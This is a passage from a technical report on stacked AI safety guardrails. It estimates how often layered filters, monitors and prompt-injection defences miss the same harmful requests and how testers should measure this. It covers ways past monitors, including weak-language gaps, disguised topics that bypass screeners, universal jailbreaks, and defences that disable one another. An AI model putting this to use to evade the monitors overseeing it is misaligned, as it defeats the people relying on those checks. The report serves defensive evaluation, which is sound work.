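Suppose two English filters each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, and the translator removes the harmful meaning from 1% of them. The joint miss rate rises from 0.25% to

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 = 0.0125, or 1.25%

A third filter would lower the combined miss rate only from 1.25% to 1.01%. The beta-factor model applies here too, with the translator as the common cause. Even so, 1.25% is far better than the 30.8% calculated above for Hindi, so translation may be well worth using for languages that the guards handle very poorly.

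Translation is also unreliable for some of the languages that guardrails handle badly. When Abdullahi and colleagues had their safety policies translated, the average quality score was 95 out of 100 in Ewe, 43 in Igbo and 0 in Tumbuka. Demirkiran and Ernstberger list translation before filtering as a possible fix for agent guards that block too much in other languages, but they did not test it. An operator could run one filter on the original text and another on the translation, so that a translation error would not affect both.

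A variant that takes less work is to leave the user's text alone and give the guard its written policy in English. The 120B gpt-oss-safeguard scored 81.5 on African-language conversations with an English policy, compared with 52.0 when the policy was in the same language as the conversation. But the same change lowered the score of DynaGuard, another guard that accepts custom policies, from 75.4 to 67.8.

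### Multilingual guards and other remedies

Training guards on more languages helps. The multilingual HaloGuard missed 31.7% of harmful answers before its developers added training aimed at its errors, and 7.5% afterwards. They drew those errors from the same benchmark that produced both figures, so the miss rate on other data is probably higher than 7.5%. *CREST* (2025) trains a guard meant to work in 100 languages on only 13, chosen by grouping similar languages and taking one or two from each group. The guard may improve less in a language that differs from the others in its group.

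Two multilingual guards can get training data from the same source. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), PolyGuard's developers used two translation models, TowerInstruct and NLLB, to extend its training data to 17 languages. HaloGuard's developers then trained their multilingual guard on about a million answers from PolyGuardMix, a dataset from the PolyGuard project. If a translation model turned a harmful phrase into a harmless one, both guards in a stack could have the same gap.

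Lowering the threshold for a weak language works only if the guard ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. Given a random hateful statement and a random harmless one in Hindi, each of the three guards scored the hateful one higher only 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. At that level, a lower threshold blocks harmless and harmful messages at nearly the same rate. Native speakers could tell the statements apart with 92% accuracy, so the text contained enough information to distinguish them.

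Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. This catches a guard's mistake only if the guard flagged the case as uncertain. Reviewing a random sample of messages in each language would also cover some that the guard passed with high confidence.

A guard can also be built into the protected model, where it can draw on what the model knows of a language. *PGuard* (2026) compares built-in and separate guards on multilingual requests. Its best built-in guard had an F1 score of 0.835, close to the 0.869 of PolyGuard, the best separate guard. But a built-in guard may share weaknesses with the model's own refusals.

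Some checks don't depend on the language of the request. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete a database can't delete it, even if the user asks in Amharic. A guard can also judge an agent's action without reading the user's request. In the tests by Demirkiran and Ernstberger, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 97.7% of unsafe steps. In 3,660 comparisons it gave the same verdict with the request as without it, so translating the request had no effect. But a guard that doesn't read the request can't use it to tell whether the user wanted an unusual action. The tests also left the rest of the agent's record in English. These checks do little for a chatbot when the harm is in the text of its answer.

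### Jargon, missing context and long documents

Specialist jargon poses a problem similar to that of a language with few speakers. A term from chemistry or finance may be rare in every guard's training data but appear in the textbooks and manuals used to train the protected model. *SingGuard* lists jargon among the difficulties of judging answers. None of the studies above measures how often two guards both miss harmful text that uses it.

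Some harmful messages contain no unusual words. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a child to keep their chats secret from her mother. A stranger could send this message, but so could an older sibling planning a surprise. A layer that receives only the message can't distinguish the two cases, so adding more such layers doesn't help. The researchers found no test for grooming, coercion or scams, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless messages of this kind.

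Very long documents cause misses because a guard may read only part of them. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and it checks only the first and last 2,048 tokens of a longer answer, so it would skip more than half of a 10,000-token answer. A second guard with similar limits would skip much of the same passage, even if it came from another company and shared no training data with the first.

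Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that a few long instructions, often numbered lists of tasks, accounted for most of the verdicts that changed after translation. With one such instruction in Swahili, the guard TS-Guard went from blocking 92% of the agent's steps to blocking 33%, but its miss rate across all the Swahili instructions rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

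## How wiring changes the result

The product rule applies only to a veto stack, where each layer can block a request by itself. Many operators combine layers differently to save money or to refuse fewer harmless requests. If two independent layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, a veto stack lets through 0.25% of them, while a cascade, which blocks a request only if both layers flag it, lets through 9.75%.

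### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap screener reads everything and a slower checker reads only what the screener flagged. The system blocks a request only if both flag it, so a harmful request gets through if either one misses it. Two independent layers with 5% miss rates both catch 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of harmful requests, which leaves 9.75%. For any two layers, independent or not, the formula is

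cascade miss rate = p₁ + p₂ − P

P is the share of harmful requests that both layers would miss if each read all of them. The formula subtracts it because those requests would otherwise count twice. Positive correlation raises P, so it makes a cascade safer. It also makes a veto stack refuse fewer harmless requests. The following figures assume that each layer also wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests:

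| | Harmful requests missed, φ = 0 | φ = 0.6 | Harmless requests refused, φ = 0 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto stack | 0.25% | 3.10% | 3.96% | 2.78% |
| Cascade | 9.75% | 6.90% | 0.04% | 1.22% |

With perfect correlation, both arrangements perform exactly like one layer, missing 5% and refusing 2%.

A checker can never catch harm that the screener missed, so adding one to a screener that already blocks requests can only raise the miss rate. Operators accept this because the checker clears most of the screener's false alarms and adds little computation, since it runs on a small part of the traffic. They can then set the screener's threshold very low. A screener that misses 1% of harmful requests, followed by an independent checker that misses 5%, lets through 5.95%. Anthropic also runs a cascade, with a probe as the screener.

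### OpenAI's biology monitor

Since 2025, OpenAI has monitored for biological misuse with a cascade of a fast topic classifier and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports recall, the share of relevant cases caught, of 96.0% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning model.

If both figures applied to the same harmful conversations and the two models' misses were independent, the pair would catch 80.4% of those conversations. Depending on how the misses overlap, the pair could catch between 79.8% and 83.8%, reaching the maximum if the reasoning model also missed everything the topic classifier missed. Correlation hardly matters here because the reasoning model misses far more than the topic classifier does.

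But the two figures come from different tests. The topic classifier had to tell biology from other subjects, while the reasoning model faced deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of it. Together they would therefore probably miss much less than 16% to 20% of ordinary harmful requests. The topic classifier's 4% miss rate also may not hold for harmful conversations. A plain question about growing a virus is obviously biology, but someone trying to avoid the monitor has a reason to disguise the subject. If the disguise works, the reasoning model never receives the conversation, even if it would easily have recognised the danger.

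OpenAI has since added topic classifiers that read the model's activations, and any one of them can send a conversation to the reasoning model. Harm now gets past this tier only if all its classifiers miss, so the product rule applies within it. Two independent classifiers that each miss 4% would together miss 0.16%. But if the reasoning model after them misses 16.2%, the whole cascade's miss rate would fall only from 19.6% to 16.3%.

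The monitor also checks prompts and answers separately, which gives it a second chance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the recall of the complete cascade on a difficult test set:

| | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI does not define the "overall" figure, but it is higher than the other two, so it can't be their average. Presumably a conversation counts as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer. On that reading, the two checks form a veto stack in which each layer is itself a cascade. If the checks were independent, both would miss 1.3% of the biology conversations, but they missed 5.2%. For cybersecurity, the expected rate is 5.1% and the actual rate was 19.4%.

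The corresponding φ is about 0.39 for biology and 0.82 for cybersecurity, where the maximum possible value is 0.87. The prompt check catches about half of the biology conversations that the answer check misses, but only 4% of the cybersecurity ones. Strong correlation is unsurprising because both checks use the same kinds of classifier and the same reasoning model.

The monitor also forms a veto stack with the model's own refusals. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get help with bioweapons from GPT-5 and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted these into six kinds and reviewed ten of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors. The conditional miss rate used in the chain rule was therefore 0 in 58. But the 58 cases cover only six kinds of jailbreak, so they are weak evidence of how the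 monitor would handle other kinds.

OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. Suppose a project needs five harmful answers and the safeguards let through 5% of requests. If the five outcomes were independent, the chance of all five requests succeeding on the first attempt would be about 3 in 10 million. But an attacker can retry, and a disguise that works for one request may work for the other four. OpenAI searches for such "universal jailbreaks", which make failures correlated across requests as well as across layers.

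### Majority votes and escalation to a person

Three layers can also vote, with the system blocking a request if at least two flag it. Harm then passes if two or all three miss, which happens at the rate

P(A and B miss) + P(A and C miss) + P(B and C miss) − 2 × P(all three miss)

If three independent layers each miss 5% of harmful requests, a majority vote lets through 0.725% of them. That is far below the 5% for a single layer, but 58 times the rate for a veto stack, in which any one layer can block a request. The vote refuses fewer harmless requests, however. If each layer wrongly flags 2% of them, a majority vote refuses 0.12% and a veto stack refuses 5.9%.

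Voting's advantage over a single layer largely disappears if some requests are hard for every layer. In the earlier example, a typical layer missed 1% of easy requests and 81% of hard ones, which made up 5% of the total. A majority vote of three such layers would miss 4.56% of all requests, compared with 5% for one layer and 2.66% for a veto stack. It would miss 90.5% of the hard requests, compared with 81% for one layer. When a typical layer is more likely than not to miss a request, the majority usually misses it too and overrules any layer that caught it.

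Sending flagged requests to a person creates another cascade. The reviewer can correct false alarms but never sees the requests that the layer failed to flag. Yang counted a "review" verdict from an action gate as a catch, which assumes that the reviewer never approves a harmful action. If a gate blocks 90% of harmful actions, passes 5% and sends 5% to a person who wrongly approves a tenth of those, the miss rate is 5.5%, compared with 5% if the reviewer made no mistakes.

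An operator could instead ask a person to decide only when two layers disagree. If the person misses a share r of the harmful cases they receive, the miss rate is

P + r × (p₁ + p₂ − 2P)

With 5% miss rates and r = 20%, this gives an overall miss rate of 2.15% for independent layers and 3.86% at φ = 0.6. The correlation also shortens the reviewer's queue, from 950 to 380 of every 10,000 harmful requests, because layers that miss the same request don't disagree about it. Someone who watched only the queue might conclude that the layers had improved.

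OpenAI can escalate whole accounts that reach a risk threshold, first to deeper automated review and then, in certain cases, to human reviewers. A reviewer who looks at the account's history may find harmful messages that the monitor let through.

### Checking only the uncertain cases

Some cascades send the checker only requests that the screener found uncertain. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the November 2026 study whose input filter appeared earlier, also tested this arrangement on its 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. Jev gives each prompt a probability of being harmful. The tiered system blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and sent those below 0.3 to the protected model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no further check. For scores in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev rated it without the prompt, blocking it at 0.5 or more. The requests ended up as follows:

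| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev blocked the prompt | 661 | 1 |
| The model refused | 12 | 3 |
| Jev checked the answer and blocked it | 7 | 6 |
| Jev checked the answer and released it | 29 | 37 |
| The model answered with no output check | 11 | 203 |

Jev scored the 11 harmful prompts in the last row as very probably safe, so the cascade didn't check the answers. An uncertainty-based cascade cannot correct confident mistakes like these. Checking every answer would have included these 11, but it would also have put another 203 harmless answers at risk of being blocked.

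The output check blocked only 19% of the answers it received to harmful prompts, and it also blocked 14% of the answers to harmless ones. The first figure is low partly because some answers to harmful prompts are safe. When one of the researchers read 40 such answers from the unprotected model, 6 were safe. Jev also judged both the prompts and the answers, and the answers it received came from prompts that were already hard for it to classify.

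The tiered system answered 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 harmless ones. With Jev as a single filter at a threshold of 0.5, the model answered 17 harmful prompts and refused 27 harmless ones. Most of this difference comes from the thresholds. Raising the single filter's threshold to 0.765 also reduces refusals to 10, and the model then answers 4.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% for the tiered system.

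The researchers got the tiered system down to 3.9% with the same number of refusals by tuning all of its thresholds, but they tuned and tested it on the same prompts. When they tuned both systems on 60% of the prompts, tested them on the rest, and allowed more refusals, the two performed identically. The tuned tiered system never used its output check.

### Why correlated false alarms help a veto stack

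In a veto stack, a harmless request gets an answer only if no layer flags it. If k layers wrongly flag shares f₁ to fₖ of harmless requests, independently of one another, the stack's false refusal rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₖ)

When layers err independently and their false-alarm rates are small, the combined rate is close to the sum of the individual rates. Four layers that each flag 2% of harmless requests refuse 7.8% together, and ten refuse 18.3%. If all ten flagged the same requests, the total would stay at 2%. For two layers with individual rates f₁ and f₂, whether or not they are independent, the combined rate is f₁ + f₂ − F, where F is the share of harmless requests that both flag. Correlation raises F, so fewer harmless requests are refused.

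In the Jev study, the false alarms did not overlap. The single filter blocked 24 harmless prompts, and the unprotected model refused 3 different ones.

The ideal pair of layers would therefore miss different harmful requests but wrongly refuse the same harmless ones. A tester has to measure the correlation between the layers' errors separately on harmful and harmless requests. Similar layers will probably have high correlations on both, so the second layer will stop few additional harmful requests and refuse few additional harmless ones. With the rates used above and φ = 0 for both kinds of error, a second layer stops another 475 of every 10,000 harmful requests and refuses another 196 of every 10,000 harmless ones. With φ = 0.6 for both, the figures fall to 190 and 78, but their ratio stays the same. The ratio improves only if the layers' misses are less correlated than their false alarms.

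### When one layer changes another's input

These formulas assume that a layer gives the same verdict in a stack as it would alone. A layer that rewrites text can break this assumption, because later layers receive the altered version. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*. They tested 13 defences against indirect prompt injection, singly and in 52 combinations, on an agent that did simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks.

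Without defences, the agent completed 80% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One stack of four defences marked outside text, neutralised suspicious passages, checked proposed tool calls and deleted text that looked like commands. With this stack, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. With a simpler pair of defences, which put delimiters around outside text and restricted the available tools, the agent completed 77.5% of tasks and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. The larger stack looked safer mainly because its agent did almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each stack, 8% succeeded against each.

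The stack of four defences failed 38 tasks. Comparing these failures with runs of the same tasks under single defences and smaller stacks showed that a single defence explained 6 of them and interactions between defences explained 30. The other 2 remained unclear. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call, often one that was not in JSON, the structured format the software expected. In one task, the agent completed a transaction under each defence alone, but its tool call was malformed under all four together.

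The order of the defences can matter too. One task required the agent to copy the title "Help me" into another file. The defence that deletes commands ignores text shorter than eight characters, so it would have skipped this title. But the marking defence ran first and lengthened the title to 23 characters, so the other defence processed it and deleted "Help" as an instruction. The agent copied only "me". Reversing the order fixed the problem.

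Interactions between layers can also weaken protection, so adding a veto is safe only if the other layers stay the same. When Chen and colleagues added the command-deleting defence to the simpler pair, attack success rose from 0.4% to 3.3%, or from about 1 in 240 attacks to 8 in 240. The added defence could delete the delimiters that identified outside text, which disabled part of another layer. Preserving the delimiters brought attack success down to zero.

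A similar repair to the four-defence stack, which kept a record of where the cleaned text came from, raised task completion from 5% to 35% with attack success still at zero. That is close to the rate expected if the stack's two halves reduced completion independently. The undefended agent completed 80% of tasks, compared with 57.5% under the marking and neutralising defences and 50% under the other two, which implies about 36% for the full stack. Some interactions also improve completion. Under attack, task completion was 75% with the simpler pair of defences, but no more than 53% with either one alone.

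Software that connects the layers can also stop one from working. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, stacked four defences meant to keep planted text out of an agent's memory. Each defence wrapped around the next, with the memory store at the centre. One of them, a reranker that decides whether to trust each retrieved memory, needed direct access to the store. The wrapping blocked that access, so the reranker failed on every question until Bhowmik fixed the code. The failure was easy to notice because it caused a crash. If the reranker had passed every memory without an error, the results would have been attributed to four defences when only three were working.

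The repaired stack had no detectable effect on accuracy beyond that of its anomaly detector, which screens each conversational turn before the agent stores anything. It used 4.5% more tokens, which was the sum of what its two model-based defences used alone. But Bhowmik ran no attacks, and the defences rarely fired. In one conversation, the anomaly detector blocked one turn out of 150, which changed the memories that the agent extracted from later turns. Only 31% of the agent's answers then matched the undefended agent's word for word. A layer that only blocks can therefore change what later layers receive if the agent has a memory.

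## How to measure whether layers fail together

To find out how often two layers miss the same case, evaluators have to run both on the same cases and count the shared misses. Counting is easy, but it takes more care to decide what the count measures and to rule out other reasons the layers might appear to fail together.

### Running every layer on every case

A tester starts with cases that people have already labelled as harmful and runs every layer on all of them, whatever the other layers decide. This produces a verdict table with one row for each case. Four invented rows could look like this:

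| Case | Language | Harmful answer with no layers | Input guard | Rule layer | Output guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Yes | Block | Pass | Block |
| 2 | English | Yes | Pass | Pass | Block |
| 3 | Hindi | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | English | No | Block | Pass | Nothing to catch |

Case 3 is a joint miss. In case 4 the model refused by itself, so the tester should leave that row out when comparing the output guard with another layer.

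To fill in the last column, the tester has to let the model answer requests that the input guard would have blocked, and keep the answers private. For an agent, the gates judge proposed actions, but the software doesn't carry them out. The tester should also save each answer and give the same text to every layer that reads answers, because the model may answer differently the next time. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed reran identical prompts with deliberate randomness turned off, and 6.3% of the answers changed.

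The table should record each layer's exact verdict, since the definition of a miss can change later. Yang let gates return "review", and one judge returned it on 47 of 560 harmful actions. That judge's miss rate is 1.4% if a review counts as a catch and 9.8% if it doesn't. Five of the study's conclusions depended on that choice, so Yang reports everything both ways. Yang also hid the written description of each action from the main judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that gave the answer away.

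### What ordinary logs leave out

A live system's logs lack part of the table. Suppose layer A sits in front of layer B in a veto stack and 1,000 harmful requests arrive. A blocks 950, so B receives only the other 50 and blocks 30 of them. If someone labelled all the traffic, the logs would show that B misses 40% of what A misses, which is enough to calculate this stack's joint miss rate. They would not show how B handles the 950 that A blocked. An operator who wanted to save money by removing A would know only that B alone misses between 20 and 970 of the 1,000.

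A cascade's log doesn't show whether the second stage would have caught what the first stage missed, because the second stage never runs on those cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a cascade at Anthropic whose first stage sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second stage.

Banks have a similar problem. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that testing a model only on cases with known outcomes can give a biased score, because earlier decisions determined which outcomes are known.

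The remedy is to send every layer a copy of each request and record its verdict, while letting only the live layers block. This is a form of shadow deployment, which *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) defines as running a new model alongside the live system without affecting it. Cunningham and colleagues tested a later version of their cascade this way, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

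That percentage is not a miss rate, because a harmful request that every layer passed would look like any other conversation. Running the layers in parallel provides the missing verdicts, but it doesn't show which requests were harmful. To get both, the tester has to send known harmful cases through the same parallel setup.

### Reading the joint table

Suppose a tester does this with 1,000 harmful cases, and layers A and B each miss 50, of which 20 are the same:

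| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A catches | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four statistics describe how far the misses overlap:

| Statistic | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B's miss rate on the cases A missed | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Ratio of joint misses to the product | 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.05) | 8 |
| φ | (0.02 − 0.0025) / 0.0475 | 0.37 |
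| Multiplication-equivalent layers | ln 0.02 / ln 0.05 | 1.31 |

The conditional miss rate of 40% is the most useful of these to an operator who already has A and is thinking of adding B. But it doesn't show whether A's misses are unusually hard for B, because B would have the same rate if it missed 40% of all harmful requests independently of A.

The ratio does make that comparison, but its maximum depends on the layers' miss rates. It can reach 20 for two layers that each miss 5%, but only 2 for two that each miss 50%. A ratio of 2 therefore means complete dependence for the weaker pair and a φ of about 0.05 for the stronger pair.

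φ has the unequal-miss-rate problem described earlier, and it becomes unstable when a layer almost never misses. If B missed only 3 of the 1,000 cases, each case that moved into or out of the joint misses would change φ by about 0.08. If B missed none, φ would be undefined, since the formula would divide zero by zero. A tester may thus learn least about the best layers.

Yang introduced the fourth statistic. If n independent layers each miss a share g of cases, together they miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

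n = ln P / ln g

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. In the example 0.05 to the power 1.31 is 0.02, so the two layers do the work of 1.31 independent ones. The statistic also works for larger stacks. If a third layer with a 5% miss rate reduced the joint misses from 20 to 12, n would rise to 1.48, and the third layer would have added about a sixth of an independent layer. This is a different measure from Kohli's effective votes, which describe how stable an average verdict is and would give 1.46 for A and B.

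Under full dependence n falls to a floor, because the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lowest individual rate:

floor = ln (lowest miss rate) / ln g

The floor is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates, as here, but higher when they don't. For layers that miss 5% and 50%, it is 1.62. At that value the weaker layer stops nothing that the stronger one lets through, so 1.62 is not a good score for that pair. Yang therefore reports the floor beside every value, and sometimes also reports where the value lies between the floor and the number of layers, calculated as (n − floor) / (number of layers − floor). For A and B this is 0.31, where 0 is full dependence and 1 is independence.

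Because g is calculated from the layers' own miss rates, n also doesn't measure how good the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of harmful requests have the ideal n of 2, but together they let through 81%. Any of these statistics should be reported with the joint miss rate.

All four are also based on only 20 joint misses. An exact 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the individual miss rates stay at 5%, n is between about 1.16 and 1.47 over that interval.

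### Three questions about failing together

Researchers often collect harmful cases by attacking the layers, and then it matters which layer they attacked. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people easily confuse:

- Can an attacker reach the same harmful goals past each layer, using prompts made for that layer?
- Do the layers miss the same prompt?
- What gets past the assembled stack when someone attacks it directly?

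The formula for φ in terms of joint misses applies to the second question. An earlier version of their study, which Yang compared results with, answered the first question while describing layers that "fail on the same inputs".

An attacker may be able to get every harmful goal past each layer separately without having a single prompt that gets past both. For example, an attacker with 100 harmful goals might find, for each one, one wording that gets past layer A and another that gets past layer B. If A catches all the wordings made for B, and B catches all those made for A, then none of the 200 prompts gets past both layers, and the correlation φ between their misses is −1.

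φ can also be high on single prompts and low over goals. Suppose a tester sends one plain request for each of 100 goals, and both layers miss the same 4. On these prompts φ is 1, so the layers look identical. An attacker then works on each layer separately and gets past A on 48 further goals and past B on the remaining 48. Each layer now fails on 52 goals, but they have only 4 in common, so φ over goals is −0.92 and the layers look almost perfectly complementary.

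Neither result shows how the assembled stack will perform. In the first example, an attacker who faces both layers at once may find new wordings that get past both for every goal, or for none of them. The separate tests did not include a search for such wordings. Layers can also change each other's input, as the previous section showed. In every comparison where Alotaibi and Ahmed had enough data to tell, the assembled stack let through more than the overlap of the separate results predicted.

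Testers should therefore measure joint misses on shared inputs when choosing between candidate layers, and test the finished stack to find out how much harm gets through. Yang recommends doing both, in that order.

### Undefended runs and repeated attacks

A test that counts harmful answers instead of verdicts needs a control run with no layers. Suppose the bare model gives a harmful answer to 150 of 1,000 attack prompts. Two filters that never block anything will let through the same 150, so φ between them will be 1. The filters do nothing, but without the control run, that result could be mistaken for a serious shared weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed found two layers like this in their own stack.

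One recommended check is to calculate φ between the outcomes with each layer in place and the outcomes for the undefended model. A value near 1 shows that the layer hardly changes which prompts succeed, even if it blocks many prompts. For example, a filter could block 600 of the 1,000 prompts without blocking any of the 150 that succeed against the undefended model.

Attacks also need repeating, because most attack programs search partly at random. A program that attacks the undefended model twice will succeed on many of the same goals both times, since some goals are easier to reach than others. The φ between those two runs was about 0.62 in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test. The φ between two layers has to exceed the φ between repeated runs before a tester can attribute the correlation to that particular pair of layers. A pair below that level may still be far from independent.

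Each run needs its own random seed. In an earlier version of the study, the runs shared one, so layers that didn't influence the search could face exactly the same attack, which raised their correlation. Two runs are also too few, because on a second protected model, a third run overturned what had looked like a clear result from the first two.

Random variation between runs also lowers the measured φ. The usual correction divides the measured φ by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between repeated attacks on each layer. A measured φ of 0.4 with repeat correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 0.73. But the correction is unreliable when the repeat correlations are rough estimates. For eight of Alotaibi and Ahmed's 21 pairs, it gave a value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

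### Splitting the table by difficulty and language

The 20 joint misses in the invented table could come from something A and B share, or from a group of cases that are hard for most layers. A tester can check by building a separate table for each group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 cases are in Hindi and the rest are in English:

| | Cases | A misses | B misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
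|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 50 | 31 | 31 | 19 | 19.2 |
| English | 950 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |

Within each language the layers fail almost independently, and nearly all of the excess comes from both being weak in Hindi. The odds ratio compares the odds that B misses a case when A missed it (20 to 30) with the odds when A caught it (30 to 920). It is 20.4 for the whole table, and would be 1 if the layers failed independently. Combining the odds ratios for each language with the Mantel–Haenszel method gives 1.12. Yang used this method to check whether mixing three collections of test cases had created the correlation between judges, and found that it had not.

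The split helps a developer decide what to fix, in this case Hindi. It does not reduce the danger, because the same 20 requests still get past both layers.

Difficulty is harder to split by than language, since nobody can read it off the case. Yang scores each case by the share of other layers that miss it, leaving out the two layers under comparison so that their own misses don't define what counts as hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the success rate against the undefended model. They also fit a model in which the log-odds of an attack on goal i getting past layer d are

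α_d + u_i

where α_d describes how weak the layer is and u_i how easily the protected model gives in on that goal. From the fitted model they calculate the φ that two layers would show if u_i were all they had in common. The result depends heavily on the chosen measure of difficulty, as the wide range in Yang's estimates showed, so a tester should report more than one.

### Errors by the grader

When a language model grades the answers, its mistakes show up in the table as the layers' mistakes, and some of them are random. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their grader the same prompt twice and found that its harmful-or-not label changed 4.7% of the time. Two layers that let through identical answers could therefore appear to differ, which lowers φ. To prevent this, Alotaibi and Ahmed had the grader judge each distinct answer five times and applied the majority label to every copy of that answer.

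Graders also sometimes refuse to judge harmful material. This happened with 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader called 167 of the 240 harmful. Software that recorded a refusal as "not harmful" would have missed all 167.

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the measured rate. Rearranged from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it is

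true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose the grader's recall, the share of harmful answers it recognises, is 70%, and it labels 2% of all answers as harmful. If it never marks a harmless answer as harmful, the true rate of harmful answers is 2.9%. If it marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, the true rate is zero. When the joint miss rate is small, even a small uncertainty about false positives can make the estimate unreliable.

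The correction is also less reliable for joint misses because they are mostly hard cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that it fails if the error rates come from a convenient validation set while the grader's errors concentrate on harder content. The formula also cannot correct the estimate when a weak grader reports no harmful answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a reported rate of zero does not set an upper limit on the true rate without independent labels from people. People should therefore read every apparent joint miss and a random sample of the answers that the grader called harmless.

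### Recording which model gave each verdict

A layer that runs on a company's model can change in the middle of a test. Yang sent a judge 112 batches of harmful and harmless actions and requested Claude Opus 5 each time, but an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field in the response that names the model that answered.

The switch also affected the collections unevenly. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between the collections could have been a difference between the two model versions. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang instead reported results for the full set and for each version. The separate results were possible only because Yang had saved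 the field identifying the version.

### How many cases a test needs

A good stack produces few joint misses, so a test may find none. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint misses in N cases is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after a test with no joint misses, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how researchers use this "rule of 3" in drug trials for side effects that no patient had.

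For stacks of layers with a 5% miss rate, the rule gives the smallest test that could support the product rule's figure:

| Layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Cases needed, with no joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 24,000 |
| 4 | 0.000625% | 480,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If three layers have a joint miss rate of 0.0125%, a test of 24,000 cases will find three joint misses on average and has only a 5% chance of finding none. To have a good chance of passing with no joint misses, the stack would need a true rate considerably lower than 0.0125%.

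The cases must also differ in substance. Eighty rewordings of each of 300 requests make 24,000 prompts, but they may contain little more information than the original 300. The rule also applies separately to each subgroup. If 240 of the 24,000 cases are in Hindi and none is a joint miss, the joint-miss rate for Hindi could still be as high as 1.25%.

A tester can save computing time by running the layers in sequence, as the chain rule allows. If the test starts with 24,000 harmful cases and each of three layers lets through 5% of what it receives, the second layer processes 1,200 cases and the third processes 60. The tester still has to collect all 24,000 cases, and loses the part of the table that shows what each layer would do without the others.

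Finding no correlation between layers can be weak evidence that they fail independently. With 1,000 cases and independent layers, φ has a standard error of about 0.03, so a test could easily miss a φ of 0.05, which roughly doubles the joint miss rate of two layers that each miss 5% of cases.

Yang also tried to show that the rule layer and the judges were independent for practical purposes. Before collecting the final verdicts, Yang set the criterion that the odds ratio must lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed, and for three of them 560 cases would have been too few to pass even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.30 in absolute value, but Yang discarded that test because a pair of judges whose misses were clearly correlated also passed it.

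### Estimating the misses that nobody saw

In live traffic, an operator can count the harmful requests that at least one layer flagged but not those that every layer passed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, since they can't see the whole population. They use a method called capture–recapture, in which they catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning: the larger the share of tagged animals in the second group, the smaller the population probably is.

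Treating each catch by a guardrail as a capture, the estimated number of unseen cases is

(caught only by A) × (caught only by B) / (caught by both)

For the invented table, this estimate is 30 × 30 / 920, or about 1, but the true number is 20. Most of the cases are easy for both layers, so their catches overlap heavily, and the larger the overlap, the fewer remaining cases the method estimates.

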